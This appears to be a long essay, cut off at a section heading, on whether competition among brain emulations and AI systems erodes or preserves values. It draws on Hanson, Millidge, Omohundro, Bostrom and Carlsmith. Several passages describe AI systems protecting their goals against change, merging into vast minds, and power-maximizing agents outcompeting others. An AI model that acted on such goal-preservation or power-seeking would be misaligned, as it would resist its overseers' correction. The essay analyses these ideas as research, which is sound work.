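In *Our Big Oops* Hanson argues that even people who don't care about fitness should worry, because lineages that adapt badly disappear and then can't achieve anything else. Values that survive only because selection is weak are safe only while the lineage that holds them survives. He also doubts that replacement by more fertile groups would solve the problem permanently, since those groups might become rich and peaceful and then drift too. In a 2024 post on Overcoming Bias he said that the dream-time essay had not considered how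 hard and painful it might be to raise selection pressure again. He is a little more hopeful in a later post on the same blog, provided that emulations or broadly human-level AI arrive before our civilization falls.

Hanson hopes for help from the technologies that the pessimists fear. A reader on Overcoming Bias objected that cultural drift sounds much like evolutionary mismatch, the failure of old traits in new surroundings. Low birth rates might be an example of either, but drift requires the culture itself to change, while mismatch can arise even if it stays the same. If Hanson is right about drift, weak selection protects values poorly in the long term. But stronger selection might preserve civilization without preserving what people now value in it.

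### Would employers copy the most docile people?

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, accepts that employers would choose carefully and thinks the result would be much less human. On the economics site Econlib, he asked why they would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little private life who serve without complaint. He also expected employers to use pain and threats of death. An emulation may have nowhere to go if its employer hurts it, unlike a free worker, who would quit.

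In a second Econlib post, Caplan cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly under threat of death. He argued that past slave owners used punishment poorly because they did not know how much each slave could do, and that copying would solve this problem. In a later restatement on Econlib (2016), he wrote that an owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and punish every other copy that did worse.

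In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that people can work very hard and remain recognizably human. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He argues that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical labor, and that emulations are best compared to the few hundred most productive people today, whom nobody motivates with torture. In his book, he adds that low wages would leave little profit in owning slaves. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

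Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80% wrong. Working from the same list of errors, Hanson put the figure at 63% and attributed half of the errors to Caplan's belief that emulations would be almost literally robots.

Caplan's point about selection is stronger than this reply suggests, because employers could choose from so many people. If docility is unrelated to ability, an employer who considers only the most docile 1% still has 80 million candidates. The most able of them would be about 5.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 6.3 for the most able person in the whole population. To defeat the argument, Hanson would have to show that docility makes people worse at demanding work, which may well be true of jobs that require initiative. The Soviet case does not settle this, since it shows that frightened scientists can do excellent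 work but not that fear improved it.

Even so, the most docile people have personalities and fall in love. Choosing which humans to emulate could produce a very obedient workforce, but Caplan's robots would probably require the deeper redesign that Hanson rules out.

Caplan thinks the emulations' docility would at least protect biological humans, who would own most of the wealth. He calculates that if emulations were more independent, a 0.5% chance of expropriation per emulation generation would add up to about 40% in a calendar year, assuming roughly a hundred generations a year.

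### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects selection to favor superorganisms over individuals who care mainly about themselves. He defines these as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks shorter than an hour. The group could also teach a million copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Workers who wanted to go on living would object, and they might soon be unable to afford hardware.

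Some people would probably accept these terms. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward survival, and slightly fewer took the opposite view. Deleting a worker differs somewhat, because the only copies left are ones that branched off earlier. But an economy built on copies of a few people would need only a few who accept the terms.

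Regular deletion could also preserve values. Copies of one saved state begin with the same motives and would be deleted before they could diverge. A superorganism could keep its founder's love of roses for as long as it could afford them. Shulman fears that if a small gain in productivity let a group expand enormously and a small loss pushed it below subsistence, competition would put groups under great pressure to adopt risky alterations, including some that might change their values. He hopes that superorganisms could prevent this by forming a singleton, with joint teams of trusted copies to enforce treaties, but he warns that the same methods could support a permanent tyranny.

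In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that shared values are hard to achieve. Firms and teams achieve them on a small scale, but nations much less so. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central emulation, it may be hard to combine what the copies learn, and the emulation that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He thinks contracts would secure most of the gains Shulman describes. For example, an emulation could agree before it is copied that its life will end when it can no longer pay for it.

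Both men therefore expect many workers to accept the end of their own copy calmly. The wish to go on living is among the deepest human values, and on either account, selection among willing people would weaken it or change what it applies to.

### Leaving the work to parts that feel nothing

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests in *Moloch* that we might be able to copy useful pieces of an emulation's mind and connect them into a system that was clearly not conscious. These "sacrificial ems" would do the work, while people and whole emulations owned the capital and lived on the income. If making these workers harmed nobody, using them would be morally no different from using today's machines. Armstrong thinks a small amount of coordination might be enough to turn a nightmare scenario into a much better one.

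The technology resembles Bostrom's networks of rented modules, but here conscious owners remain in charge. Those owners would still, like the music lover, lose ground to anyone who reinvests more. The proposal also requires more knowledge of the brain than Hanson assumes. Hanson told a reader who commented on Caplan's first review that nobody knows of a part for self-awareness that could be removed while leaving the rest working. Anyone who learned how to do that could probably also make the changes Alexander fears.

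### If other AI comes first

Hanson expected emulations within about a century, when other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. According to Alexander, Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they said 5% to 10% of the way. At that pace, getting all the way would take 200 to 400 years, and Alexander reports that Hanson settled on at least 400. Alexander objected that AI researchers in surveys generally estimated less than 50 years, and that Hanson seemed not to have asked any neuroscientists about emulation. When the writer Calum Chace called Hanson's view dogmatic, Hanson replied in *Chace on Age of Em* that expecting emulations first was no more dogmatic than expecting other kinds of AI first.

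By late 2026 the opposite order looks much more likely, because nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems that aren't copies of any particular brain do skilled work in many fields.

Some of Hanson's predictions do not depend on whether emulations arrive before other kinds of AI. Copying should push wages for any job that a copyable worker can do toward the cost of hardware, and buyers will usually want copies of the best few workers, whether or not these began as people. Companies can also start an AI system for one task and shut it down afterwards, much like a spur, Hanson's term for an emulation copied to do one short task.

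The predictions that make Hanson's economy seem bearable come from human psychology. They are the 12-hour day, the marriages, and the clans whose members trust each other more than families do. His evidence that life under competition has been worth living comes from human psychology too. Advanced AI might also work out how brains function before anyone emulates one. The knowledge needed to redesign emulations would then exist before the first ones arrived, and there might be little need for their labor.

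## The case that competition itself produces and keeps values

Hanson's workers stay recognizably human because nobody knows how to change them very much. Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, makes a bolder claim that also covers minds that were never human. In a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, he argued that fierce competition gave humans friendship and fairness, and that it might create something similar among trillions of competing AI systems.

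### Why harsh competition produces variety

Millidge begins with plankton, which live on the same sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere and compete intensely. If competition always favored one best design, a single kind should have replaced all the others long ago. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* extends the puzzle to genetic variety in general, which both selection and drift ought to wear away. Millidge gives four reasons why nature is still full of variety.

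*Diminishing returns* mean that each further improvement tends to bring less than the last. A bakery that doubles its ovens will not double its sales once everyone nearby has bread. Organisms also have *finite energy budgets*. An animal cannot use the same energy for both speed and armor, so no design is best at everything. In *niche construction*, the presence of one species creates openings for others, much as a successful bakery creates customers for a jam shop.

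The last reason is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Variety lasts when rarity is an advantage. Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, give the example of an orchid that offers insects no nectar and has either yellow or purple flowers. Insects learn to avoid a color after finding no nectar, so whichever color becomes common starts to do worse. Millidge compares this to politics, where the other players band together against anyone who is about to take over.

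Bacteria provide good evidence that this happens even in very simple surroundings. Since 1988 researchers have kept twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks with a little sugar, moving about 1% of each population to a fresh flask every day. According to *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*, nine of the twelve split into two lineages that lived side by side for tens of thousands of generations. In the best-studied population, one lineage grows faster on the sugar, while the other is better at living on acetate, a waste product, and at surviving after the sugar runs out.

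But rarity does not always save the weaker type. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025), Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues tested pairs of strains carrying mutations from the early years of the same experiment. In about 80% of pairs, the fitter strain's advantage depended on how common each strain was. It usually shrank as the fitter strain spread, partly because a fast-growing majority uses up the sugar sooner, leaving less time for its lead to grow. The advantage clearly reversed in only two pairs, which might therefore coexist. In most of the others, the weaker strain would still disappear, though often hundreds of generations later than it otherwise would.

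Rose gardens could also either survive or disappear. Suppose that paving the yard gives a bakery a 1% advantage when almost all its rivals have gardens, and that this advantage shrinks steadily as paving spreads. If the advantage would fall to −1% once every bakery had paved, paving stops spreading at half the bakeries and the rest keep their gardens. If it would fall only to 0.5%, paving still takes over, but going from 1% to 99% of bakeries takes about 1,300 generations, compared with 924 if the advantage stayed at 1%.

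Variety can also exist without value. Plankton presumably value nothing, and an economy could contain a million kinds of specialist, none of whom enjoys anything. Self-redesign further weakens the connection between variety and value. The two bacterial lineages persist because neither does the other's job as well, but an agent that could retrain its copies might fill both niches itself, as one company can own both the bakery and the jam shop. Its copies would then behave in many different ways but share a single set of motives.

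### How competition could make creatures kind

Millidge argues that cooperating groups have an advantage, so competition favors whatever holds a group together. Affection gives an animal allies who help when it is in trouble, and anger makes it punish cheats. He thinks envy helps stop any member from becoming so much more powerful than the rest that the group can't hold it to its agreements. He explains play and curiosity as ways of exploring. Many animals have similar drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so he doubts that these values are unique to humans.

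Honor, charity and justice are more abstract. Millidge thinks societies built such values on top of the drives, put them into words and taught them to children because the values kept cooperation going. He describes liberalism as a social technology that lets people with different beliefs work together, and points out that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Societies of AI systems might invent something similar for the same reasons.

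Millidge (2023), in *Computational anatomy of human values*, offered an admittedly speculative account of how this works in the brain. Inborn rewards are strong when people lack food, water or shelter, but give little guidance once they have them. People fill the gap with concepts they learn from their culture, mostly through language. These concepts are only loosely tied to inborn drives. The account helps his case in one respect, because AI systems trained on human writing learn the same concepts. But he also observes that people sometimes change their values dramatically after a conversation or reading something new, so values that are this easy to learn may also be easy to replace.

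A reader of *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the online transcript of the talk, thought that human values are much more arbitrary than Millidge believes. Evolution could have produced other tool-using, social omnivores whose instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's, though both legs are good for walking. Competition may likewise ensure that something serves the function of friendship, but not that we would call it friendship.

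### Whether slack only yields drift

Millidge doubts that slack can preserve these values if competition produced them. When selection weakens, he says, traits drift. Most changes to a good design make it worse, so the usual result is lower fitness and strange habits that even those who have them do not really value. His 2023 essay adds that people in rich countries, who can easily meet their basic needs, often complain that life lacks meaning. He thinks this is because human minds work best when people are striving and have little to spare.

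The argument fits traits that nobody chooses, such as the eyes of cave fish, better than it fits a baker who grows roses. Slack lets the baker act on a desire, and the desire determines how the baker uses the slack. Drift becomes a better description over many generations, because nothing ensures that the baker's grandchildren will like roses.

Hanson's work on cultural drift offers some support for Millidge, but it also suggests that values can shift in a particular direction when selection is weak. In *The past and future of good and evil*, Hanson proposes that weak selection on cultures has let people drift back toward the habits and attitudes of foragers, which our genes make more natural to us than those of farmers. He worries about where this leads, though many people would call such a return to older human preferences an improvement. Agents that could rewrite their inherited desires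 might have nothing comparable to drift back to, so Millidge's warning could apply to them more than to us.

### Six conditions for cooperative values

Millidge does not claim that competition produces such values everywhere. He lists six conditions and considers how advanced AI might affect them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any single agent | One agent may outgrow every coalition |
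| Gains from working together | Agents with opposite aims have nothing to trade | Agents with one narrow aim have less to trade |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many values exist to stop it | Agents that can read each other's minds may not need those values |
| Memory and reputation | A cheat loses future partners | Longer lives and better memories make cheating costlier |
| Good communication | Large groups have to negotiate | Agents could exchange thoughts directly |
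| Limited computing power | Fixed rules are cheaper than fresh calculation | Cheap calculation makes rules unnecessary |

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, addresses equal power by distinguishing an agent that is stronger than any other from one that is stronger than all the others combined. Among 500 agents, one that is a hundred times as strong as each of the others is still much weaker than the other 499 together. Millidge expects coalitions to hold back a would-be ruler and diminishing returns to intelligence to keep leaders from pulling far ahead. But he also counts the erosion of values through competition among the risks of a world with many AI systems.

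Reputation matters because cheating often pays the first time. Suppose two bakeries earn $3 each from an honest deal and $1 each if both cheat, while a bakery that cheats an honest partner earns $5 and leaves the partner with nothing. In a single deal, each earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose that a cheated partner never deals honestly again, and that after every deal there is a probability *w* of another one. A bakery that stays honest then earns 3/(1 − *w*) dollars on average, and one that cheats earns 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so honesty earns more whenever *w* is greater than one half.

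Agents that live for centuries and forget nothing would pass this threshold easily. But self-redesign could make reputation less useful, because an agent's record reliably predicts its conduct only while the agent stays much the same. A copy that will soon be deleted also has no future deals of its own to lose, so only concern for its clan's reputation or for the copies that come after it would keep it honest.

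### When calculation replaces rules

Self-redesign threatens the condition about computing power most directly. Millidge regards a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" as compressed game theory. Stealing usually harms the thief, so an agent that can't work out the exceptions does better to follow the rule. Suppose one deal in ten offers a safe chance to gain an extra $20 by cheating. An agent that checks every deal for such chances gains an average of $2 per deal before the cost of checking. It does worse than an agent that always follows the honest rule if each check costs $5 in staff time, but better if each check costs ten cents.

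Millidge concedes that this agent would have no values in our sense, even if it never found a good moment to cheat. He suggests in his 2023 essay that redesign might well push agents in this direction. He writes that more intelligent people tend to rely more on explicit reasoning, and that many people wish habit and instinct controlled them less. He thinks advanced AI might show the same tendencies.

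Evolutionary models give only limited guidance here, since most don't specify whether the players understand the game. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that in many models, individuals copy whoever is doing well, which would make little sense for someone who could compare the options directly. Models that include reflection give mixed results. Bear and Rand found that selection could favor thinking things through when it helped agents cheat without consequences, but never when it led them to override an impulse to cheat. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) showed that this result depends on how the effort required for thinking is distributed. Under other assumptions, selection can produce agents that cheat by instinct but cooperate when they reflect and realize that cheating would have consequences later.

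Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that infer what others believe and want, and cooperation still emerged (*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*). This suggests that agents that calculate can still cooperate, although experiments with competing AI systems would test this more directly. But these agents cooperated with others they judged to be like themselves, which is much narrower than kindness.

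### What merging would do

Game theory assumes separate agents, and Millidge accepts that its conclusions could change if agents merged. He thinks poor coordination has kept empires from growing forever. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer a province had to send a general, who might want the throne for himself, whereas an AI system could send a copy of itself. The result might be enormous minds built from specialized parts, much as animals are built from cells. A part that began to reproduce for its own benefit would be like a cancer. Bostrom describes similar networks of modules, but he fears they might contain no conscious beings.

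Millidge hopes that such a mind would have fairly decent values, because it would have to offer newcomers something they cared about. One reply to the talk suggests that this offer could be very small. If a mind that cares about paperclips absorbs one that cares about staples and has 1% of the bargaining power, the merged mind could care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both might be better off. On these terms, values survive in proportion to their holders' bargaining power when they merge. The music lover would therefore do better to merge early, because its share of wealth keeps shrinking.

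### Caring about friends and acting friendly

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to the talk, said that Millidge had conflated two distinctions. Someone may care about friendship for its own sake, or may act like a friend to get something else. Among those who want something else, some follow a habit they worked out earlier, and others work out what to do each time. Millidge worries about calculation replacing habit, but Byrnes thinks this hardly matters, because neither kind of person cares about friendship for its own sake.

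Such habits are also fragile. Byrnes used one kind of appointment calendar for five years and changed it when someone suggested a better one. He has walked the same way for decades but would change his gait at once if he had to wear high heels. If betrayal became advantageous, a calculating agent would betray its allies immediately, and an agent with a merely useful habit of friendliness would do so as soon as the idea occurred to it. This doesn't require superintelligence, since everyone regularly drops habits that have stopped working.

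Byrnes also compares the talk to a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, attributed to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber thought that an AI that wanted to compress its sensory data better would take up science and art. Science would help somewhat, but Yudkowsky replied that the AI would do far better by arranging to receive encrypted strings of zeros and then the key to them. Similarly, friendship may be better than fighting everyone without being a competitor's best option. For example, an AI system that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself instead of looking for friends.

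Caring about friends has one competitive advantage that this reply doesn't refute. A partner who would never betray you is worth more than one who is always checking whether betrayal would benefit them. Agents that really care might therefore get better offers, provided that others can tell, and the mind-reading that Millidge imagines would make this easier. But an agent that can redesign itself might remove its ability to break agreements, which would earn it the same trust without any affection.

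Byrnes considers the desires that evolution built into us highly robust, unlike habits. They are robust partly because people cannot edit them. An agent that could edit its desires might not want to, and if it loved its friends, it would at least have a reason to refuse.

### Cooperation among the strong

Other readers accepted that AI systems might cooperate but asked who would benefit. One reader could imagine machines with trust, coalitions and even a kind of affection, but saw no reason to be confident that these would extend to humans, or to machines that can feel anything. The same reader noted that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be lifeless. Another pointed out that people often cooperate even when they don't benefit from it. This works while they deal only with other humans, but makes them easy to exploit once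 they also deal with selfish, flexible minds that multiply quickly.

A broader objection was that no natural force, including slack and competition, systematically produces goodness, so the failings of one are not a reason to rely on the other.

Millidge mostly agreed, saying that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but that this depends on the circumstances. He still thinks many different kinds of agent may end up cooperating, though their cooperation might exclude humans and might not involve anything we would call good values. Someone replied that human cooperation arose among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging.

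His argument remains a good answer to Sotala, whose argument works only if nearly everything people value is a handicap. Cooperation is likely to stay useful for a long time. His argument is a weaker answer to Bostrom, who asks only whether agents might get the benefits of cooperation without the feelings.

Millidge admits he has no good solution for a world of many AI systems. He suggests giving values that overlap with ours to as many systems as possible, so that they can band together against the few that lack those values. He would also like to connect human brains to computers, so that people could take part in the society these systems form instead of watching it. The first proposal depends on people supplying the values at the start and on the systems keeping them when they later redesign themselves.

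## The case that self-redesign would let agents keep their values

Millidge hopes to give AI systems values that overlap with ours, but this will help only if the systems keep those values once they can rewrite themselves. There is a simple reason to think they would. An agent that loves roses can foresee that it would grow fewer of them if it redesigned itself and lost interest in them, so it has a reason to keep that love while it improves everything else.

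### Why an agent would protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the best-known version of this argument. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their *utility functions*, the rules that score how much they want each possible outcome. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and wants to keep them until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. Because a change of goals would affect everything an agent did afterwards, Omohundro expects advanced systems to study themselves in detail and make their goals explicit before they alter themselves.

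The argument depends on which goals the agent uses to judge a change. Suppose a pill would replace a baker's love of roses with a love of concrete. Concrete is plentiful, so the pill would make the baker more content. A baker who wants there to be roses will refuse it, but one who only wants to be content will take it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) raises the same possibility for highly intelligent AI systems, which may find ways to replace their goals with something easier to achieve. Omohundro's example is a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. Changing the number on the counter would satisfy a robot that wants a high number, but not one that wants to win games.

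Even an agent that protects its goals may not keep all of them. A baker who prefers roses to tulips, tulips to lilies and lilies to roses could pay a little for each swap and end up with the original roses and less money. Making these preferences consistent means giving up at least one of them. Omohundro points out that markets and evolution create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that some competitor is already exploiting, whereas an agent that inspects itself can look for all of them.

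Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a similar case for goal preservation but limits it to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. He also lists situations in which an agent might change even those, and competition could make some of them more common. An agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify this, because partners would otherwise refuse to deal with it. It might also delete some of its goals if storing them took a lot of resources relative to the chance that they would ever affect a decision. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals to promote a marketer's products, and that the loser of a war would rather have some of its goals rewritten than be destroyed. In an economy like Hanson's, where most workers earn little more than their hardware costs,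 many agents might be unable to refuse such offers.

### Exact copies and new types

An agent that wants to preserve its values also needs a reliable way to pass them on. Software can be copied without the errors that occur when living things reproduce. Bostrom suggests that emulations could check several times that a copy is identical to the original before running it. Computers already make such checks by comparing short digital fingerprints of the original and the copy. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a randomly damaged copy has about a one in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of passing. Making a trillion copies a day for a million years would produce fewer than 10<sup>21</sup> copies. Even if all of them were randomly damaged, the chance that any would pass is less than one in 10<sup>56</sup>.

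*AGI and Lock-in* makes the stronger claim that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly. Institutions built on it could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The claim is about what is possible, and doing this would be much easier for an institution with no serious rivals than for one that had to keep up with them.

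Bostrom accepts that advanced agents could prevent random mutations, but argues that new types would still arise in other ways. Even a perfect copy would change as it learned, matured, met new ideas and installed new abilities. Combining modules from different minds may also have unpredictable results. To prevent all this, a society might have to ban individual experiments, self-improvement and any changes to its own organization. Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable, and it would presumably also lose to any rival that kept improving.

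He suggests a partial remedy, which he calls a *safety pact*. Before an upgrade, an emulation could make a copy of itself and give the copy the power to reverse the upgrade within a fixed time. Suppose each upgrade has a 1% chance of corrupting the emulation's values. After 1,000 upgrades, the chance that its values are still intact is about 0.004%. If the copies catch and reverse 99% of the corruptions, the chance rises to about 90%. But a copy that has not had the upgrade may struggle to judge a more capable mind.

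Bostrom's other reply, which is harder to answer, is that exact copying preserves every kind of motive, including the ambition of people alive today who would gladly give up leisure to multiply. An agent that loves roses can protect its own values perfectly and still face rivals with that ambition.

### Competing now and spending later

One answer to such rivals is to behave as they do until the competition is over. In his 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, illustrates the idea by comparing a utilitarian with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally do with them. Writers on AI use the term *strategy-stealing assumption* for the claim that agents with good values can always copy their rivals' methods like this.

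To see how much patience can be worth, take an agent that reinvests all its returns and grows by 10% a period. A second agent starts equally rich and earns the same returns, but spends a twentieth of them on roses, so it grows by 9.5%. Each period multiplies its holdings relative to the first agent's by 1.095/1.10, or about 0.9955. They halve in

ln 2 / ln(1.10/1.095) ≈ 152 periods

By then the second agent has about 980,000 times its original fortune, and it has spent about 52,000 times its original fortune on roses. If it had waited to buy them, it would have had 1,960,000 times its original fortune. So if it doesn't mind when the roses grow, it can have far more of them by waiting.

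The table compares four ways of spending. The fourth agent spends a fixed sum every period, equal to 0.5% of its original fortune, which is also what the second agent spends in its first period.

| Spending on roses | Holdings relative to a rival that spends nothing, after 152 periods | After 304 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| A twentieth of returns from the start | 50% | 25% |
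| A twentieth of returns after period 152 | 100% | 50% |
| The same fixed sum every period | 95% | 95% |

Postponing the spending only delays the loss of ground, which begins as soon as the spending does. To avoid it altogether, the agent has to wait until nobody can use a larger share against it, perhaps because property has become secure and there is nothing left to claim. If the agent wants to spend only a fixed sum on its roses, it can set aside 5% of its original fortune, which at 10% interest pays for them forever. It gives up that 5% once and then keeps pace. An agent with capital can therefore afford a garden that never grows, even in endless competition, but a worker who earns barely enough to rent hardware has nothing to set aside.

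Some values can't be satisfied later. A baker who wants to sit among roses with a friend this summer gains nothing from a bigger garden after the friend has died. Waiting works better for values that an agent can satisfy at any time and in bulk, such as a wish for as much happiness as possible, than for most of what people enjoy.

### Where patience fails

Carlsmith doubts that agents with good values can always match their rivals, even if building AI systems that faithfully pursue those values takes no extra resources. His main example is the *power-maximizer* (which he first called a "locust"), an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake. Unlike a paperclip-maximizer, which conquers a galaxy to turn it into paperclips, a power-maximizer might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A patient agent that values roses could match that speed only by burning the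 resources it was saving for them.

Two agents that both want to use the galaxy can agree to slow down, since racing harms both. A power-maximizer has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn resources to grow faster. Carlsmith thinks the same problem could arise with weapons, which power-maximizers enjoy building and agents with other goals would rather spend less on.

How much this matters depends partly on how easily resources in space can be defended. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them, and so expected unrestrained power-maximizers to destroy only about 20% of the future's value. The commenter argued that attacking across long distances in space is slow and takes a lot of resources, though the most efficient large structures there might be easy targets. Easy defense would protect what slower agents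 already held, but it would also let power-maximizers keep whatever they reached first, so a small advantage in speed could matter a great deal.

Carlsmith admits that his example is a little unfair, because he can choose the worst rival from all possible value systems. Real competition might never produce a pure power-maximizer. But he thinks there would still be pressure toward maximizing power, so agents that do so only partly could gain influence too.

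Moral limits on how an agent competes cause a different problem. A paperclip-maximizer may be willing to lie, cheat and steal, while a good agent may not be. An agent can put off growing roses until it has won, but if it values honesty, it has to be honest while it competes. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, which an agent that cares about preventing them would count as a loss, whatever it did with its winnings. Carlsmith adds that agents with good values may have to protect frail biological humans, whom an enemy could threaten. These handicaps matter only against rivals that do not share them, and Millidge would reply that agents that cheat lose partners.

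Waiting can also change what an agent wants. Carlsmith notes that an agent may come to value means as ends, and that competition may reward this. People do this too, as when someone who saved for retirement can't bear to spend the money. Over a long wait, an agent may create thousands of successors, and those that enjoy acquiring things for their own sake may do so slightly more eagerly. Because the agent's love of roses doesn't affect what it does during the wait, selection can't act against that love, except through the small amount of storage it takes up, and can't correct it if it changes. Without deliberate protection, the love could drift or fade long before the agent could act on it.

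Such protection costs money. Carlsmith points out that agents that don't care what their successors value can avoid this expense. An agent that spends a twentieth of its returns on checking its successors falls behind as fast as one that spends a twentieth on roses, losing half its relative holdings every 152 periods. It can't postpone the checking, because the plan depends on its values surviving the wait.

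### The price of checking one's successors

An online essay on whether competition will stop shaping values estimates at least a 30% chance that it will continue to do so indefinitely. The essay and the discussion below it focus on the disadvantage of trying to preserve values. Agents that are happy for any successor to gain power can try new designs and send out copies freely, while agents that want successors with the same values have to be careful. People already face a mild form of this choice. Some give to charity while young because they fear losing the desire to give, and some religious people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith.

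The author does not expect complete recklessness to win. An agent that redesigns itself carelessly may leave many descendants that have nothing in common with it, so its own type does not spread. Competition should favor some intermediate amount of care, which would leave values open to gradual change. The author compares this to countries whose colonies broke away but became very influential, and so still spread much of the parent country's influence.

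The author doubts that an agent could preserve its goals simply by storing them in a separate file and copying that file unchanged into every successor. In the author's view, powerful AI systems are too messy to divide so neatly, and a component labeled "goals" may not be what determines their behavior. A successor with different concepts might also interpret the same file differently. For example, the instruction "grow roses" would be unclear to a successor that does not distinguish roses from other flowers.

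One commenter thought the problem was temporary. A thousand years after AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, agents might be taking stars apart for energy, and checking a successor might take a single joule. An agent would lose vastly more if its successor turned against it, so any sensible agent would be willing to spend ten times the energy the check required. The commenter accepted that the first agents might need a lot of resources to work out how to check their successors, but they would largely need to do this only once, and there might be only a handful of redesigns before they solved the problem.

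The author replied that the problem could get harder as minds become more capable. A superintelligence could almost certainly work out in five minutes how to make a human-sized mind share its values, but it might not be able to do this with another superintelligence. Each new kind of mind might then require new ideas and more spending.

The table on spending shows that the effect of spending on checks depends heavily on whether it ends. An agent that gives up 5% of its holdings once will always have 95% as much as its rival. If it instead spends a twentieth of its returns on checks for ten periods, and nothing after that, it will have about 96% as much. If it has to spend that twentieth forever, its share eventually falls to almost nothing. The commenter's view is therefore more convincing for a distant future in which designs have stopped changing much than for the early period, when designs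 change quickly and the most resources are left to claim. The author speculates that recklessness is most advantageous in those early conditions. If reckless agents claim most of the resources while checking still requires substantial spending, the careful ones may keep their values but have few resources to act on them.

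## How much faster deliberate redesign works than blind variation

Careful agents fall behind most when designs are changing quickly, so the speed of self-redesign matters a lot. Selection alone would take about nine centuries to remove a garden that reduces a bakery's growth by 1%. Deliberate change is surely faster, but nobody has compared their speeds on a whole mind. The best measurements come from short computer programs and from companies that use AI to build better AI.

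### Two ways for an average to change

The *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970, puts selection and deliberate change in the same units. Take any trait that agents can have more or less of, such as hours of leisure, and write *z* for the amount each agent has. Over some period each agent's share of the population grows or shrinks by a factor *v*, its relative fitness. Then

change in average *z* = Cov(*v*, *z*) + E(*v* × Δ*z*)

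The first term, a covariance, measures whether agents with more of the trait grow faster than the rest. It is negative if leisure slows growth, and zero if leisure does not affect it or if all agents take the same amount. In the second term, Δ*z* is the change in the trait within an agent, or between an agent and its successors, and E is the average over all agents. Each change is multiplied by *v* because agents that have grown count for more in the new average.

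*Price's equation made clear* describes the first term as selection and the second, *transmission*, as everything else. The equation doesn't imply that either is larger. If *v* records what actually happened, the first term also includes drift, because chance events such as a fire can shrink an agent's share. Chance can affect the second term too, and *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, which applies the equation to online communities, treats that term as random change. Self-redesign also contributes to the second term, but it makes changes in a direction someone has chosen.

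Suppose three agents each run 100 copies of themselves. Leisure costs money, so the agent that takes the least can afford the most copies by the end of the period.

| Agent | Weekly leisure | Copies at the end | *v* | Weekly leisure if the others imitate A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 hours | 105 | 1.05 | 10 hours |
| B | 20 hours | 100 | 1.00 | 15 hours |
| C | 30 hours | 95 | 0.95 | 20 hours |

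If nobody changes their habits, only the first term matters:

[(0.05 × −10) + (0 × 0) + (−0.05 × 10)] / 3 = −0.33 hours

Average leisure falls by 20 minutes, from 20 hours to 19 hours 40 minutes. Now suppose that B and C notice A's success and move halfway toward A's schedule. The second term is then

[(1.05 × 0) + (1.00 × −5) + (0.95 × −10)] / 3 = −4.83 hours

Imitation removes another 4 hours 50 minutes, more than fourteen times as much as selection. Selection alone would need 18 such periods to bring the average down as far. The gap widens when the differences in growth are smaller. If A gained only 0.5% and C lost only 0.5%, selection would remove two minutes and imitation nearly five hours.

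The second term can also be positive. If all three agents redesigned themselves to have one more hour of leisure a week, average leisure would still rise by 40 minutes after subtracting the 20 minutes lost to selection.

Human culture may already work largely through this second term. Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that traditions that look well designed may owe more to biases in how people pass them on than to selection among traditions.

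### Improvement without failures

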